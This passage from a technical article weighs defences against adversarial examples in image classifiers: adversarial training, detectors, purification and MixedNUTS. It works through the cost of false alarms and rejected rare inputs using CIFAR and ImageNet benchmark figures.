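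The benchmark by Croce and colleagues also includes a case where a training-time prior fails. Adversarial training prepares a network for small changes to each pixel value, but fog changes many values by a large amount. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures with heavy artificial fog, an ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained ones scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. But the effect depends on the type of damage. Averaged over all the corruptions in the benchmark, one large adversarially trained network scored 82.8%, compared with 73.5% for an ordinary one.

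### The cost of false alarms

A high detection rate is less useful when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of a million inputs are attacks, and a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly rejecting 5% of ordinary inputs, the usual rate in the experiments above. It then rejects 95 attacks and 49,995 ordinary inputs, so only about 0.2% of the rejected inputs are attacks. At 30 seconds each, a person would need about 417 hours to check all the rejections.

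| Attacks per million inputs | Attacks rejected | Ordinary inputs rejected | Attacks as a share of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 49,995 | 0.19% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 100,000 | 95,000 | 45,000 | 68% |

With 100 attacks, a detector that catches 95% of them would need a false alarm rate of about one in 10,500 for half of its rejections to be attacks. Researchers could hardly measure such a low rate on CIFAR-10, because its 10,000 test pictures would produce only about one false alarm. The 95% detection rate is also optimistic if it comes from attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector.

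Adversarial training has a similar problem, although its mistakes are harder to see. Suppose the 100 attacks always fool an ordinary network. The CIFAR-10 leader would resist about 74 of them, but its clean accuracy is 1.1 points lower than the ordinary Wide ResNet's, so it would make about 11,000 more errors on ordinary inputs. It is worth using only if an error caused by an attack does at least 150 times as much harm as an ordinary one. For the average robust network in Bunzel's comparison, which loses 7.6 points of clean accuracy and resists 53% of attacks, the ratio is about 1,400.

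The right choice therefore depends on how often attacks occur and how much damage they do. A photo-sorting program may not need any of these defences. A content filter may face constant attempts to evade it, and a single error in an access-control system may be serious enough to justify thousands of false alarms.

### Rare inputs that are perfectly valid

False alarms are also more common for some kinds of ordinary input than for others. A Gibbs penalty can be just as large for an unusual picture of a frog as for an attack or a picture from a broken camera. Suppose that 2% of a system's ordinary pictures show frogs half hidden by leaves, and that the detector rejects 60% of those. If it rejects 3.9% of the other pictures, its overall false alarm rate is still about 5%, and that figure alone doesn't show that the system rejects most pictures of half-hidden frogs.

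Liu and colleagues mention identifying rare diseases as a use for out-of-distribution detection. Rejecting a scan helps if it shows a disease missing from the training data, because the classifier has no correct label to give. But if the scan shows an uncommon form of a disease the classifier knows, rejecting it loses an answer that may be right. The energy alone can't distinguish these cases. Designers can at least measure false alarms separately for each class and for known rare groups, and send rejected scans to a doctor instead of discarding them.

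Purification treats rare inputs differently but not necessarily better. It may remove the unusual feature and then give a confident label, so nobody knows to check the input. The training-time route can teach the network to handle rare inputs if the training set contains enough of them, but the outside pictures need to be chosen carefully. If they include valid but unusual frogs, the penalty will teach the network to treat such frogs as unfamiliar.

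### When the routes work better together

The best reason to combine the routes is that they can handle different failures. Adversarial training helps a classifier keep the right label when an input changes slightly, but the classifier still has no suitable label for an image outside its classes, such as a house number. A detector can reject that image, and ProoD does this without changing the labels a robust classifier assigns.

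A post-training step can also recover some of the clean accuracy that adversarial training loses. MixedNUTS does this by combining the outputs of an ordinary classifier and a robust one, without further training. The table compares it with the most robust single network in the benchmark that has the same design as its robust classifier.

| Dataset | Clean, robust network alone | Clean, MixedNUTS | AutoAttack, robust network alone | AutoAttack, MixedNUTS |
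|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.25% | 95.19% | 70.69% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.22% | 83.08% | 42.66% | 41.80% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.62% | 81.48% | 59.68% | 58.50% |

MixedNUTS, which doesn't use a prior over inputs, gives up about one point of robust accuracy to gain two to eight points of clean accuracy. By the calculation above, that tradeoff would suit most systems where attacks are rare.

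Rejection can also add some protection against small attacks, and we can use Tramèr's theorem to estimate how much. Networks that Rebuffi and colleagues trained in 2021 without extra real pictures had a robust accuracy of about 64% at 8/255 and 79% at 4/255. The reverse construction would turn the 79% classifier into a detector that is robust on 79% of pictures at 8/255, a gain of about 15 points. But its clean accuracy would also be only 79%, because it would reject many ordinary pictures. It would also need the same impractical search.

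Purifying only the pictures that a detector flags takes less computation than purifying all of them. If the detector flags 5% of pictures and purification takes 38 times as long as a prediction, the average picture takes as long as 2.9 predictions, instead of 39 when every picture is purified. Purifying flagged pictures can also rescue some ordinary ones that the system would otherwise reject. However, an attack that gets past the detector also avoids the purifier, so this arrangement is only as robust as the detector and the original classifier together.

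The failure rates of two defences can be multiplied only if their failures are independent. If a robust classifier mislabels 26% of attacked pictures and a detector catches half of all attacks, independent failures would let 13% through. More can get through when an adaptive attacker looks for pictures that cause both failures. PixelDefend added no robustness to an adversarially trained classifier when Athalye and colleagues attacked the two together. A second defence helps when the changes that fool the classifier also make the picture easier to detect, and only an attack on the whole system can test whether they do.
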